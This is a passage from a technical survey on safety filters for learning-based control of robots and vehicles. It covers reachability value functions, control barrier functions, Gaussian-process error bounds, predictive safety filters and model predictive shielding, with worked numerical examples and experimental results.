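Recomputing V took about two seconds for the simplest quadrotor model and can take much longer for other models. During the computation, the system relies on an error bound that new measurements may already have contradicted.

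Both studies deal with this by using the positive values of V as well as the boundary where it equals zero. For any α ≥ 0, κ can keep the system inside the set of states with V(x) ≥ α. In continuous time, this requires the error bound to be correct only along the edge of that set, because the state has to cross the edge to leave. In the running example, V(x) = 3 − |x| everywhere in the safe set except within 0.1 of the centre, so these sets are smaller intervals around zero. Suppose the real error stays within 0.1 up to |x| = 1.5 but is much larger further out. The filter can then no longer guarantee |x| ≤ 2, but it can still guarantee |x| ≤ 1.5, because full correction moves the state from 1.5 to at most 1.4.

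Since it isn't known where the bound is wrong, the filter has to react to warning signs. Akametalu and colleagues compare each measured error with the predicted range. Their reliability margin is 1 in the middle of the range, 0 at its ends and negative outside. If the margin falls to a threshold, the filter shrinks the safe set to the states whose V is at least as high as the current state's. For example, suppose x = 1.6, the range is ±0.1 and the measured error is 0.095. The margin is then 0.05, which is below the threshold of 0.1 they used in their flights, so the filter would try to keep the state within |x| ≤ 1.6 until the next update.

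Fisac and colleagues instead add the new measurements to the GP and calculate the probability that the error at the current state still lies in the old range. Suppose the GP predicted an error of 0 with σ = 0.05, which gives a 95% range of ±0.098. If new measurements move the prediction to 0.08 and σ stays the same, the probability drops to 64%. When it falls below a chosen threshold, κ takes over until the probability recovers.

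This test limits the risk that V falls at the current state, but not the risk over the whole flight. Fisac and colleagues also derived a test for the whole flight, which calculates the probability that the error bound is correct along the entire edge of at least one suitable set V(x) ≥ α. But this involves the joint probability of many errors, and the available numerical methods could handle only about 25 states at a time. The researchers used the simpler test on the drone.

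### Learning to fly from free fall

Both studies tested their filters on quadrotors following a changing target altitude, with motion-capture cameras measuring the state. Akametalu and colleagues modelled the altitude, vertical speed and rotor speed. The drone had to stay between 0.5 and 2.8 metres, and the target was deliberately set outside these limits at times. The first 60-second run used a cautious error bound and was safe. The GP trained on data from that run then produced a safe set that was too large. Five seconds into the second run, a measured error came close to the end of the predicted range, so the filter shrank the set. It did so several more times during the run. After another update, the new safe set was between the first two in size.

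A further experiment started with an error bound ten times smaller, which was wrong everywhere. A standard filter, which didn't check the bound against measurements, let the drone hit the ground twice. With the check, the drone retreated to the safest state in its table and stayed there until the GP had produced a better bound.

Fisac and colleagues started a drone in mid-air with a policy whose weights were all zero, which let the drone fall. The filter applied full thrust and stopped the fall just above the floor, then kept intervening while the policy learned. After about 40 seconds, the policy could make the drone climb towards its target, and after 60 seconds the drone roughly followed the target. From then on, the filter intervened only during steep descents.

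They also switched on a fan near the floor mid-flight. The drone repeatedly hit the ground without the check on the error bound, but stayed away from the disturbed air with it. These were single flights, and the models had only two or three state coordinates. Still, the flights were a hard test of the claim about arbitrary policies, since none of the earlier methods could have started safely from a policy that lets the drone fall.

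Frequent intervention slows learning because, while κ has control, the data contain little information about how the policy's own inputs would have worked. Akametalu and colleagues therefore add the term −w log(V(x) − α) to the policy's cost, where w is a weight and α is the value of V at the edge of the current safe set. The cost rises steeply near the edge, so the policy learns to stay away from it. In a simulation where a cart had to swing up a pole without leaving a one-metre track, the policy learned the task faster with the extra term, and the filter intervened less.

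### What the filter requires

The solver stores V as a table with one entry for each grid cell. With 100 cells per axis, two state coordinates need 10⁴ cells and six need 10¹². At four bytes per cell, one copy of the larger table takes 4 terabytes, and the solver has to update all of it in every round. *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) puts the practical limit at five coordinates, while a quadrotor that moves and turns freely has twelve. The paper reports that attempts at seven used very coarse grids and quickly accumulated numerical errors.

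Engineers can sometimes split a system into parts that hardly affect each other and analyse each part separately, as in the drone experiments, where another controller handled sideways motion. Schoellig and colleagues also mention filters that don't need a grid. Some use barrier functions, which usually certify a smaller safe set, and others plan a recovery at every step.

The engineer must know the failure states in advance and describe them with a function l(x). These states can form any shape, so round obstacles and winding roads are no harder than boxes. A variant of the equation covers reach-avoid tasks, where the system has to reach a target without entering a forbidden region on the way. The basic filter doesn't guarantee stability, so it would let a drone oscillate forever inside the safe set.

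The filter also needs a measurement of the full state, because it looks up the value of V at that state. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (Tabbara, Yang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the measured state with a learned summary of camera images.

### Neural networks in place of the grid

DeepReach trains a neural network to approximate V(x, t) without needing correct values of V as training data, which would require solving the problem first. Training draws random states and times and penalises the network for violating the differential equation and for differing from l(x) at the end time T. It begins at T and gradually moves to earlier times, so that the known values at T can spread backwards.

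Bansal and Tomlin found that DeepReach's accuracy depends heavily on the activation function. The network needs to represent the slopes of V well, because both the differential equation and κ depend on them. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its slope is constant within each piece and jumps between pieces. DeepReach uses sine functions, which represent slopes more accurately. On a pursuit problem with a known solution, ReLU, tanh and sigmoid networks had mean squared errors about ten times as large as the sine network's. Wang and Wu (2023), in *Enhancing the Performance of DeepReach on High-Dimensional Systems through Optimizing Activation Functions*, later tried other activation functions on systems with three and nine coordinates.

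| Problem | State coordinates | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| One vehicle pursues another, relative positions | 3 | 16 hours |
| The same problem, separate positions | 6 | 17 hours |
| One vehicle pursues two others | 9 | 20 hours |
| Two cars pass a stranded car | 10 | 25 hours |

For the three-coordinate problem, DeepReach misclassified 0.43% of the volume. Doubling the number of coordinates hardly changed the accuracy or the training time. Bansal and Tomlin explain that the effort depends on how complicated V is, and V was equally complicated in both versions. They don't expect DeepReach to avoid exponential growth in general, but suspect that V has a simple structure for many common robots.

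In the three-vehicle problem, engineers would usually analyse each pair of vehicles separately and combine the results. This misses situations in which the pursuer can force the other two to collide with each other while they try to escape. DeepReach found such situations by solving the full system, and simulated trajectories confirmed one of them.

Reinforcement learning can also train the network, using recorded transitions instead of the differential equation. Tabbara and colleagues use a discounted recursion without a disturbance:

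V(x) = (1 − η)l(x) + η min{ l(x), max_u V(f(x, u)) }

where η is slightly below 1. Discounting gives less weight to distant violations, which can make an unsafe state look safe. Suppose the margin is 1 for the next 69 steps and −1 from then on. With η = 0.99, V is just above zero at the start, so the filter would accept a state from which failure is certain.

### Getting a guarantee back

A network that is accurate on average can still be wrong about the states that matter for safety. Bansal and Tomlin acknowledge that prediction errors are inevitable and make theoretical guarantees difficult.

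*Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) corrects for these errors by raising the safety threshold from 0 to a value δ. If we simulated the network's safe controller from every state, δ would be the highest learned value among the states from which the controller fails. Every state with a learned value above δ is therefore safe under this controller. In the running example, suppose the network has learned V(x) = 2.2 − |x|, so the safe set would be |x| ≤ 2.2. States just beyond 2 fail even though their learned value is almost 0.2. So δ is 0.2, and only states with |x| < 2 remain in the safe set.

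In practice, engineers can simulate only a finite sample of states, which gives an estimate of δ. A single badly misjudged state in the sample can raise the estimate and exclude a large region that is mostly safe. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, therefore allow some failures. They draw N random states from the proposed safe set, simulate the controller from each one and count the failures, k. They then choose ε and q such that

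Σ (N choose i) εⁱ(1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ q, summed over i = 0 to k

With probability at least 1 − q, at most a fraction ε of the set is unsafe. For example, if none of about 368,000 sampled states fails, then at most 0.01% of the set is unsafe, with probability at least 1 − 10⁻¹⁶. Lin and Bansal also proved that conformal prediction leads to the same formula.

For three vehicles with nine state coordinates, tolerating some failures made the set about 45% larger but lowered its certified safe share from 99.999% to 99.974%. Lin and Bansal also retrained the network on the simulated outcomes, penalizing optimistic errors a thousand times as heavily as cautious ones. They then looked for the largest set of which at most 0.01% was unsafe. Retraining enlarged this set by 2.3% for the three vehicles and by 9.6% for a landing rocket with six coordinates. When the rocket also had to avoid no-go zones, only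 the retrained network yielded a set that met the 0.01% limit, and that set was sizeable.

These percentages refer to states drawn at random from the whole set. A filter hands over control to the safe controller at the set's edge, and if the unsafe states are concentrated there, that controller will fail at a rate higher than ε. Repeating a run from the same state will give the same result, because the simulations contain no randomness.

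Other work tries to improve the network itself. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) combines learning with model predictive control, which repeatedly plans ahead by optimisation. It cites another 2025 work that seeks certifiable results through a new, Lipschitz continuous value function. Continuity matters because V can jump at the edge of the safe set, and a smooth network can't reproduce a jump. In the running example, V is 1 at |x| = 2, but just beyond that point the worst future margin has no lower limit.

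Lin and Bansal's certificates also assume exact simulator dynamics and no disturbances. Lin and Bansal leave worst-case disturbances to future work. With an uncertain model, one simulation per state isn't enough, because the controller might fail only under a particular sequence of errors. The certificates therefore don't cover the GP error ranges that Akametalu and Fisac's filters handle. To cover those ranges, the engineer still needs either a way to check the network against every permitted error or a system small enough for the grid.

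## Filters from barrier functions: inputs that enter the dynamics linearly

A reachability filter needs the value function V, and computing V requires a grid or a network that covers the whole state space. A barrier function b(x) can replace V. It must be non-negative on a chosen safe set and satisfy one inequality there, but the set need not be the largest possible. Engineers can sometimes write a barrier function by hand, even for systems with many state coordinates. The filter then solves a small optimisation problem at every step. For continuous-time models, this problem is easy if the input enters the dynamics linearly.

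### The barrier condition

The safe set contains all states with b(x) ≥ 0. In discrete time, the filter accepts an input if

b(next state) ≥ (1 − η)b(x)

where η lies between 0 and 1. The barrier function may lose at most the share η of its present value in one step, so it never becomes negative.

In the running example, let b(x) = 2 − |x|, η = 0.5 and e = 0.1. At x = 1.8, b is 0.2, so b must be at least 0.1 at the next state, which means |x| ≤ 1.9. The next state is at most 2.26 + u, so the input must be at most −0.36. If the policy proposes −0.1, the filter applies −0.36, the closest input that meets the condition. The reachability filter accepted inputs up to −0.26 and replaced all others with −0.5.

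The barrier filter also starts to intervene further from the edge. At x = 1, it accepts inputs up to 0.2, whereas the reachability filter accepts every input the motor can produce. With η = 1, the condition only requires the next state to be in the safe set, and both filters accept the same inputs.

In continuous time, the condition limits the rate at which b changes:

db/dt + γ(b(x)) ≥ 0

where γ is an increasing function with γ(0) = 0. Far inside the set, b may fall quickly. At the edge, where b = 0, it may not fall at all.

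### From the condition to a quadratic program

A system is control-affine if its dynamics have the form

dx/dt = f(x) + G(x)u

Here f describes how the state changes without any input, and G describes the effect of the input. Both can be nonlinear in x. Many robots and vehicles have this form, because forces and torques enter the equations of motion linearly. By the chain rule,

db/dt = ∇b(x)·f(x) + ∇b(x)·G(x)u

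The filter knows the current state, so u is the only unknown. The barrier condition becomes a·u + c ≥ 0, with a = ∇b·G and c = ∇b·f + γ(b). The filter looks for the input closest to the policy's proposal π(x):

minimise ‖u − π(x)‖² subject to a·u + c ≥ 0

This is a quadratic program, since the objective is quadratic and the constraint is linear. With a single barrier and no limits on the input, the solution is

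u = π(x) + max(0, −(a·π(x) + c)) a/‖a‖²

Motor limits and further barriers add more linear constraints, and standard solvers still find the best input within milliseconds.

In discrete time, the condition applies b to the next state, so the filter may have to solve a small nonconvex problem even when the input affects that state linearly. Schoellig and colleagues note that the problem is convex if b at the next state is a concave function of u. The running example satisfies this because its dynamics are linear and 2 − |x| is concave.

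### Deep reinforcement learning behind a barrier

Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, put such a filter behind two deep reinforcement learning algorithms, TRPO and DDPG. They assume that the model error depends only on the state, and learn it with a GP. The GP's uncertainty band therefore changes the constant c but leaves the constraint linear in u. They also use linear barrier functions, b(x) = pᵀx + q, which keep the problem a quadratic program in discrete time. Several such functions together describe a safe region with flat faces.

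A filter can slow learning if the algorithm keeps improving a policy that the machine never follows. Cheng and colleagues therefore train a second network to imitate the filter's past corrections and add its output to the policy. The next update starts from the behaviour that the filter allowed.

The method was tested on two simulated tasks. In the first, a pendulum had to stay within 1 radian of upright, while the model overestimated its mass and length by 40%. In the second, the fourth car in a line of five had to save fuel and stay at least 2 metres from its neighbours.

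With the filter, neither task had a safety violation during learning. Without it, the pendulum often left its permitted range, and almost all car trials had collisions, even late in training. DDPG never found a good driving policy, but the filter still prevented collisions. In the pendulum's first episode, the filter held it near the edge of the permitted range. By the last episode, the policy was safe without corrections.

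The theorem doesn't fully cover these experiments. It assumes that the model's error doesn't depend on the input, but the pendulum's error does, because the wrong mass and length made the model underestimate the effect of the torque by almost two thirds. The theorem also relies on the GP's uncertainty band. Cheng and colleagues let the engineer choose its width and mention two standard deviations as an example for 95% confidence, but a band of that width gives 95% confidence only at each state separately.

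### When the error depends on the input

If a car is twice as heavy as its model assumes, the same braking force slows it half as much, so the prediction error grows with the braking force. *Pointwise Feasibility of Gaussian Process-based Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty* (Castañeda, Choi and colleagues, 2021) handles such errors for control-affine systems.

They learn only the error in db/dt, which is a single number however many coordinates the state has. Each measurement is the observed change in b over a short interval, divided by its length, minus the rate that the model predicted. The error has the form Δ₀(x) + Δ₁(x)u, and they choose a kernel with a separate part for Δ₀ and for each entry of Δ₁. The GP's prediction is then linear in u and its variance is quadratic in u. The standard deviation can be written as ‖S(x)(1, u)‖ for some matrix S(x), so the barrier condition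 becomes

w(x)u + v(x) ≥ β‖S(x)(1, u)‖

Here w is the predicted effect of the input on db/dt, and v is the predicted db/dt without any input, plus γ(b). The inequality is a second-order cone constraint, so the problem remains convex. The filter took about 7 milliseconds per step on a laptop.

Without input limits, a linear constraint always has a solution if the input affects b, but a cone constraint may have none because a stronger input also adds uncertainty. Suppose there is one input, with v = −0.4, w = 1 and an uncertainty βσ of √(0.01 + q²u²), where q determines how fast the uncertainty grows with the input.

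| q | Smallest input that meets the condition |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 4.0 |
| 1 or more | none |

Once q reaches 1, each extra unit of input adds at least as much uncertainty as predicted benefit. With several inputs, the filter is guaranteed to have a solution if the benefit grows faster than the uncertainty in at least one input direction. Castañeda and colleagues show that such a direction exists if the matrix β²SᵤᵀSᵤ − wᵀw has a negative eigenvalue, where Sᵤ contains the columns of S that multiply u. Without such a direction, a solution may still exist if v is large enough for the system to need little or no input, and they derive the exact condition for this case.

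Castañeda and colleagues simulated a car with a target speed of 24 metres per second behind another car driving at 14. The car had to keep a distance of at least 1.8 seconds times its own speed. Its true mass was 3,300 kilograms, twice the value in the model. In the first run, which was unsafe by design, the filter relied on the model alone, and the car violated the distance limit after about seven seconds. They fitted the GP to data from that run, drove until the new filter had no solution, added the new data and repeated the process. After seven runs and 189 measurements, the filter had a solution throughout and performed almost as well as one that used the true dynamics. In the runs with the GP, the car never became unsafe while the filter still had a solution.

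The proven band is also very wide. Castañeda and colleagues use an older formula, β² = 2B² + 300γ ln³((n + 1)/δ), where γ is the maximum information gain. With B = 1, γ = 10, δ = 0.05 and 189 measurements, β is about 1,300, compared with about 6 under the formula in the first section. A filter with the larger value would rarely find a solution, so the simulated filter presumably used a much narrower band.

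### Braking early to learn how the brakes work

A car that has only cruised at a steady speed has little data about its brakes. When it gets close to another car, the uncertainty about braking may leave the filter without a solution. *Probabilistic Safe Online Learning with Control Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Choi and colleagues, 2022) therefore presents an algorithm that gathers this data in advance. The algorithm monitors the eigenvalue from the feasibility condition. When the eigenvalue rises almost to zero, the algorithm applies an input in the safe direction, records the result and updates the GP, even if the system is far from danger.

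In a simulation without prior data, the car started 100 metres behind the other car. The algorithm took such a measurement while the car was still approaching its target speed, which enlarged the region where the filter was certain to have a solution. According to the theorem, the system stays in the safe set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ if the barrier function is valid and a safe direction is known at the start. The theorem also sets no limit on the size of the test inputs, although the GP's confidence bound holds only for a bounded set of inputs. A journal version of this work appeared in 2025.

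### Finding a valid barrier function

Cheng's and Castañeda's filters take b as given, and the obvious choice is often wrong. In the running example, the constraint |x| ≤ 3 suggests b(x) = 3 − |x|. At x = 2.5, the filter with η = 0.5 would accept an input of −0.35, and the worst error would then take the state to 2.75, where the condition requires an input of −0.525. The motor can't produce an input that large. No controller can guarantee safety from x = 2.5, yet the filter's condition can still be met there.

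With a valid barrier function, every state in the safe set has an acceptable input. Castañeda and colleagues design the barrier function b from the approximate model and assume it is also valid for the true system. They argue that this assumption holds for many systems if the model correctly describes which parts of the motion the inputs can influence. Schoellig and colleagues say that barrier functions are difficult to construct for nonlinear systems in general. The value function from reachability analysis can serve as a barrier function, but computing it again requires a grid over the states.

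Jagtap, Pappas and Zamani (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Unknown Nonlinear Systems using Gaussian Processes*, search for a barrier function b after learning the dynamics. They assume that f is unknown and G is known, and fit a GP to noisy measurements of f. The function b must be non-negative at all starting states and negative at all unsafe ones. At every state, at least one input from a finite list must keep b from falling for every model error inside the GP's band. This is stricter than the usual barrier condition, which allows b to fall inside the safe set.

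The engineer chooses the form of b, such as a quadratic polynomial. A satisfiability solver finds coefficients that work at a sample of states, then searches for counterexamples and uses them to correct the coefficients, as in the search for neural Lyapunov functions. If the solver finds no counterexample, b is valid for the learned model. The controller respects the input limits because it only uses inputs from the list. The search may never finish, or it may show that no function of the chosen form works.

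Jagtap and colleagues tested this on a simulated jet engine with two state coordinates, 35 measurements and nine possible inputs. They found a quadratic barrier function and state that the engine avoids the unsafe region with probability at least 98.39%. The RKHS norm and the information gain in their theorem's formula for β were too hard to compute, so they fixed the error band at 0.05 and estimated from a million random realisations how often the true error would stay within it. The 98.39% guarantee therefore depends on the accuracy of that estimate.

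Engineers can also train a neural network as the barrier function. *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, cites work on learning barriers from expert demonstrations or by supervised learning, and on refining them with reachability analysis. Demonstrations help only if they are safe and cover the relevant states. Like a neural Lyapunov function, a trained barrier needs separate verification.

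*Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (2025) uses barrier functions that depend on both the state and the input. A filter can evaluate such a function for a proposed input without predicting the next state. But without a model, proving that the function is valid requires other assumptions, for example about how fast the dynamics can change between measurements.

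### When the input acts too late

The quadratic program can only correct an input that appears in db/dt, so b must have what control engineers call relative degree one. Suppose a cart drives towards a wall, its brakes set its deceleration, and b is the distance to the wall. Then db/dt is minus the speed, which the brakes can't change instantly. The factor a in the constraint is therefore zero, and the filter can't use the brakes to satisfy the constraint. Castañeda's car avoided this problem because its barrier function, distance minus 1.8 times speed, included the speed.

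High-order barrier functions build such a function step by step. The engineer defines ψ = db/dt + b and applies the barrier condition to ψ instead of b:

dψ/dt + ψ ≥ 0

Both terms without a derivative can be multiplied by positive factors other than 1. If ψ stays non-negative, the rate at which b falls can't exceed b, so b stays non-negative too. For a cart 4 metres from the wall at 3 metres per second, ψ = 4 − 3 = 1. A deceleration of A changes ψ at the rate A − 3, so the condition requires A ≥ 2 metres per second squared. Constant braking at 1.13 metres per second squared would have stopped the cart in time, so the filter brakes harder than necessary at first.

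This remedy adds the assumption that ψ is non-negative at the start. For the cart, this means the distance in metres must be at least the speed in metres per second, which excludes some states from which the cart could still stop. The input must also reliably affect the second derivative of b. Learning the model error requires measurements of that derivative, which are usually noisier than measurements of the first.

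*Learning High-Order Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control with Gaussian Processes* (2024) combines this construction with a GP. The result is again a cone program, with feasibility conditions like those of Castañeda and colleagues. *Learning Piecewise Residuals of Control Barrier Functions for Safety of Switching Systems* (2024) extends the analysis to systems that switch between different dynamics.

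### When the motor is too weak

Input limits can leave the filter without a solution even if the model is perfect. At the edge of the cart's safe set, where ψ = 0, the required deceleration numerically equals the speed. At 10 metres per second and 10 metres from the wall, it is therefore 10 metres per second squared. If the brakes can deliver only 5, the filter has no solution, even though full braking would stop the cart exactly at the wall. Similarly, at 24 metres per second and the minimum distance, the condition for Castañeda's car requires a deceleration of about 5.6 metres per second squared, which may not be achievable on a wet road.

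Cheng and colleagues include the input limits in their quadratic program and let the filter miss the barrier condition by an amount ε, with a very large penalty, so the program always has a solution. They prove that the state stays in a slightly larger set, where b ≥ −ε/η, if the filter never needs a larger ε anywhere in that set. This assumption can fail. In the running example with e = 0.12, b = 2 − |x| and η = 0.5, the filter needs ε = 0.02 at x = 2, so the larger set would be |x| ≤ 2.04. But at x = 2.04 it needs ε = 0.048, and the worst error drives the state further out at every step.

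A better remedy is to choose b with the limits in mind. Zhao, He and Liu (2022), in *Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models*, do this for systems where the input affects the second derivative of the distance d to danger. They use a safety index, which is a barrier function with the opposite sign:

φ(x) = d_min − d − k·(rate of change of d)

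States with φ ≤ 0 are safe. The larger k is, the earlier the system has to brake. For the cart, the required deceleration at the edge of the safe set is the speed divided by k, so with a maximum deceleration of 5 and a top speed of 10, k must be at least 2. At top speed, the cart then has to stay at least 20 metres from the wall, twice its actual stopping distance.

Zhao and colleagues derive a suitable k for an unknown system. They place a grid over the states and, for each grid point, record one permitted input that makes d fall more slowly or rise faster. They train the GP on the resulting transitions and add a margin for the states between grid points, as Berkenkamp and colleagues did for Lyapunov functions. If the grid is fine enough, their formula gives a k for which, with high probability, every state has a safe input within the limits.

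The method assumes that at every state some permitted input can change the rate of d in the safe direction by at least a fixed amount. This assumption fails for a car on ice or one with failed brakes. The method also requires Lipschitz constants, noise-free measurements and a recorded transition for every grid point, including those next to the obstacle, so it suits a simulator better than a machine that has to stay safe while it collects data. The dynamics don't have to be linear in the input, because the filter uses a line search instead of a quadratic program to look for a safe input.

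In a simulation, a robot arm with two joints and four state coordinates had to avoid a wall. The grid required 2,516 transitions, and the formula gave k = 2.54. Every tested state had a safe input at that value, whereas many had none at k = 0.1. Zhao and colleagues also tried the method on Safety Gym, a set of tasks in which simulated robots move or push objects around hazards. These tasks have too many dimensions for an ordinary GP, so they used a deep GP, which has no proven error bound and therefore provides no guarantee. The filtered policy caused about 1% as many violations as standard reinforcement learning.

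If the dynamics are known polynomials, the engineer can include input limits in a sum-of-squares search for a barrier function, similar to the search for Lyapunov functions. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2023 method of this kind that uses convex optimisation to construct and verify barrier and Lyapunov functions under input constraints. The method doesn't need a grid, but its sum-of-squares problems still grow rapidly.

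## Filters that keep a recovery trajectory available

Before the system starts, engineers using a reachability or barrier filter must find a function that covers the whole safe set. A predictive safety filter needs less preparation. At every step, it plans a trajectory from the current state into a small set already known to be invariant, such as the states close to a hover or a standstill. If such a plan can begin with the policy's proposed input, the filter passes that input on, because the system can then follow the rest of the plan.

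### Planning a way back

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, extended this idea from linear to nonlinear systems. At a state x, the filter chooses planned inputs v₀ to v_(N−1) that

minimise ‖v₀ − π(x)‖

subject to three conditions:

- the plan starts at z₀ = x and follows the model, z_(i+1) = f(z_i, v_i);
- all planned states and inputs satisfy the constraints;
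- the last state z_N lies in the known invariant set, called the terminal set.

The filter applies v₀ and makes a new plan at the next step. This is model predictive control with an unusual objective, in which the plan only has to stay close to the policy's proposal and end somewhere safe.

In the running example, let the terminal set be |x| ≤ 1, which is invariant even under the initial error bound of e = 0.3. Suppose learning has since reduced e to 0.1. From x = 1.8, full correction under the worst error takes the state to 1.76, 1.71, 1.65, 1.59, 1.50, 1.40, 1.28, 1.14 and 0.97, so it reaches the terminal set in nine steps. A filter that plans only five steps ahead rejects x = 1.8, although it is safe. An N-step plan exists if |x| ≤ 2 − 1.2^(−N).

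| Steps in the plan | Largest state with a way back | Inputs accepted at x = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.60 | none |
| 9 | 1.81 | up to −0.49 |
| 20 | 1.97 | up to −0.29 |
| no limit (reachability filter) | 2.00 | up to −0.26 |

The terminal set keeps the filter from accepting plans that end just before an accident. From x = 2.5, for example, the worst error can't cause a violation before the fourth step, so without a terminal set the filter would accept a three-step plan.

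Sometimes the filter finds no full-length plan at the next step. The remainder of the previous plan still leads to the terminal set, so the filter solves the problem again with N − 1 steps, then N − 2, and so on. Once the state is in the terminal set, a simple controller supplied by the engineer takes over until a full plan exists again.

The planning problem grows much more slowly with the number of state coordinates than a grid does. For a drone with twelve coordinates and four inputs, a 20-step plan has 80 unknown input values, while a grid with 100 cells per axis has 10²⁴ cells. But the planning problem is nonconvex for most nonlinear systems, and the solver has to finish before the next input is due. If the solver fails to find a plan that exists, the filter only becomes more conservative.

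### Leaving room for errors along the plan

If the filter fixed all planned inputs in advance, each error in the running example would grow by 20% per step while new errors kept arriving. The uncertainty would be ±0.1 after one step, ±0.22 after two and ±1.29 after seven, which is too wide for the terminal set, so no fixed sequence of nine inputs could pass the check.

A plan can account for the real system's ability to correct errors as they appear. After a first step at full force, the plan uses only 0.38 out of the motor's 0.5 and keeps 0.12 in reserve for corrections. The correction −1.2(x − z) then cancels each deviation from the planned state z within one step. The uncertainty stays at ±0.1, and the plan still reaches the terminal set in nine steps.

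Wabersich and Zeilinger create this reserve by tightening the constraints along the plan. At step i, they shrink every limit by the share

ε(1 − rⁱ)/(1 − r)

where ε sets the size of the reserve and r, between 0 and 1, describes how quickly some feedback law could bring the real trajectory back to the planned one. The filter doesn't need to know this law, which only has to exist.

The filter also rejects plans that pass through regions where the learned model is too uncertain, so the model needs to be accurate only along the plans it accepts. According to the theorem, for every ε, a small enough model error lets the filter keep the system safe at all times with a chosen probability. The filter works with any policy, but a plan must exist at the start, and the sets of allowed states and inputs must have flat faces.

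The filter was tested on a simulated pendulum that had to swing from hanging to upright without overshooting by more than 5 degrees. On the other side, it could swing no more than 60 degrees from hanging. The initial data covered only the region near the bottom. The terminal set contained angles within 30 degrees of hanging and speeds of up to 30 degrees per second, where the motor could stay off. The policy always pushed at full force in one direction or the other, and a random search chose when to switch.

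After eight episodes, or 30 seconds, the pendulum reached the top without having violated a constraint. The filter intervened less often as the model improved. Without the filter, the same learning method violated the constraints.

The reserve in this test was large. With r = 0.995 and ε = 0.02, the limits at the end of the 20-step plan were 38% tighter than the actual limits. The researchers chose these values through simulations. They also set the model's uncertainty band at one standard deviation, much narrower than a guarantee for all times would normally require.

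If the real error exceeds the assumed one, the system can reach a state where neither a new plan nor the old one works. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) adds a second planning problem for this case. It penalizes constraint violations instead of forbidding them, so it always has a solution, and its solutions steer the system back to states where the original filter works. The proof uses the smallest possible penalty as a barrier function, so nobody has to write one by hand.

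### Ellipsoids around a Gaussian process's predictions

Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, showed how to plan with a GP model whose error bound holds for the whole plan. Their algorithm, SafeMPC, encloses the possible states at each planned step in an ellipsoid with centre p and shape matrix Q.

To predict the next ellipsoid, SafeMPC linearises the prior model h at the centre and uses the GP's prediction there. It then bounds everything this leaves out. For a state and input at distance r from the centre, each coordinate of the next state can differ from the approximation by at most

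βσ + L_h r²/2 + L_g r

where σ is the GP's uncertainty at the centre, L_h limits how fast the slope of h changes, and L_g is the Lipschitz constant of the model error g. SafeMPC encloses this error in a second ellipsoid and adds the two. Since the confidence bound covers all states and inputs at once, the real trajectory stays inside all the ellipsoids with probability at least 1 − δ. Unlike PILCO's moment matching, this doesn't treat the errors at different steps as independent.

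The safe region has to be a polytope, a region with flat faces, because the check is then a short formula. An ellipsoid lies on the permitted side of the face aᵀx ≤ c exactly when

aᵀp + √(aᵀQa) ≤ c

For example, let the face be x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2, the centre (1.5, 0.2), and Q diagonal with entries 0.04 and 0.01. The left side of the condition is 1.7 + √0.05 ≈ 1.92, which is less than 2, so the ellipsoid passes. The conditions for the input limits and the terminal set have the same form, and the solver can differentiate all of them. The space around an obstacle doesn't fit this scheme, because a robot has to be beyond only one of the obstacle's faces to be outside it, not all of them.

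SafeMPC plans a sequence of linear feedback laws, each with its own offset, so that the ellipsoids grow more slowly than they would with fixed inputs. A second plan can optimize performance over a longer horizon, using any model, as long as it shares its first input with the safe plan. If no new safe plan exists, the system continues with the old one and then switches to the backup controller. The theorem guarantees safety at all times with probability at least 1 − δ if the system starts in the terminal set.

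Koller and colleagues simulated SafeMPC exploring the dynamics of an upright pendulum whose motor was too weak to recover from large angles. They started with 25 measurements from the terminal set and tried plans of one to five steps. SafeMPC learned little with one-step plans because the pendulum could move only one step outside the terminal set. Four steps worked best. With five, the last ellipsoid was often too large to fit in the terminal set, which slowed exploration while data were scarce.

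A longer plan therefore doesn't always enlarge the region the system can explore. It did in the running example, where exact corrections kept the uncertainty constant, but SafeMPC's ellipsoids grew. The experiment also fixed β at 2 instead of the proven value, so even these results relied on less caution than the theorem requires.

### Simulating one backup policy

An engineer can avoid the search for a plan by choosing the recovery manoeuvre in advance. Osbert Bastani proposed this method, called model predictive shielding, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019). The shield predicts the next state under the learned policy, then simulates a fixed backup policy from there. If the backup reaches an invariant set within N steps without violating a constraint, the state is recoverable and the learned policy keeps control. Otherwise, the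 backup takes over.

For a car or a ground robot, braking can serve as the backup. In *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019), the robot may continue as long as it could still stop safely. Simulating braking takes N evaluations of the model, which is much less computation than optimising N inputs.

The shield accepts only states from which its backup works. In the running example, the linear backup u = −0.25x keeps |x| ≤ 2 invariant, but under the worst error it moves the state from 1.8 to 1.81 and never brings it to the terminal set |x| ≤ 1. A shield with this backup and terminal set would therefore reject 1.8 whatever the horizon. The backup u = −0.5x, clipped to ±0.5, brakes at full force from 1.8 and reaches the terminal set in nine steps. A predictive safety filter computes such manoeuvres itself, and can also swerve where a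 fixed backup would only brake.

### Recovery under learned dynamics

Bastani's original shield assumes known, deterministic dynamics. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) replace the known dynamics with a GP learned from the system's own data. They call a state ε-recoverable if, when the learned policy acts for one step and the backup policy takes over for the next N steps, the system has a probability of at least 1 − ε of both staying safe throughout and entering the invariant set at some point. This probability accounts for bounded disturbances and sensor noise.

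The backup is a linear-quadratic regulator, a linear policy that is optimal for a linearised model with quadratic costs. It has the form

u = u₀ − K(x − x₀)

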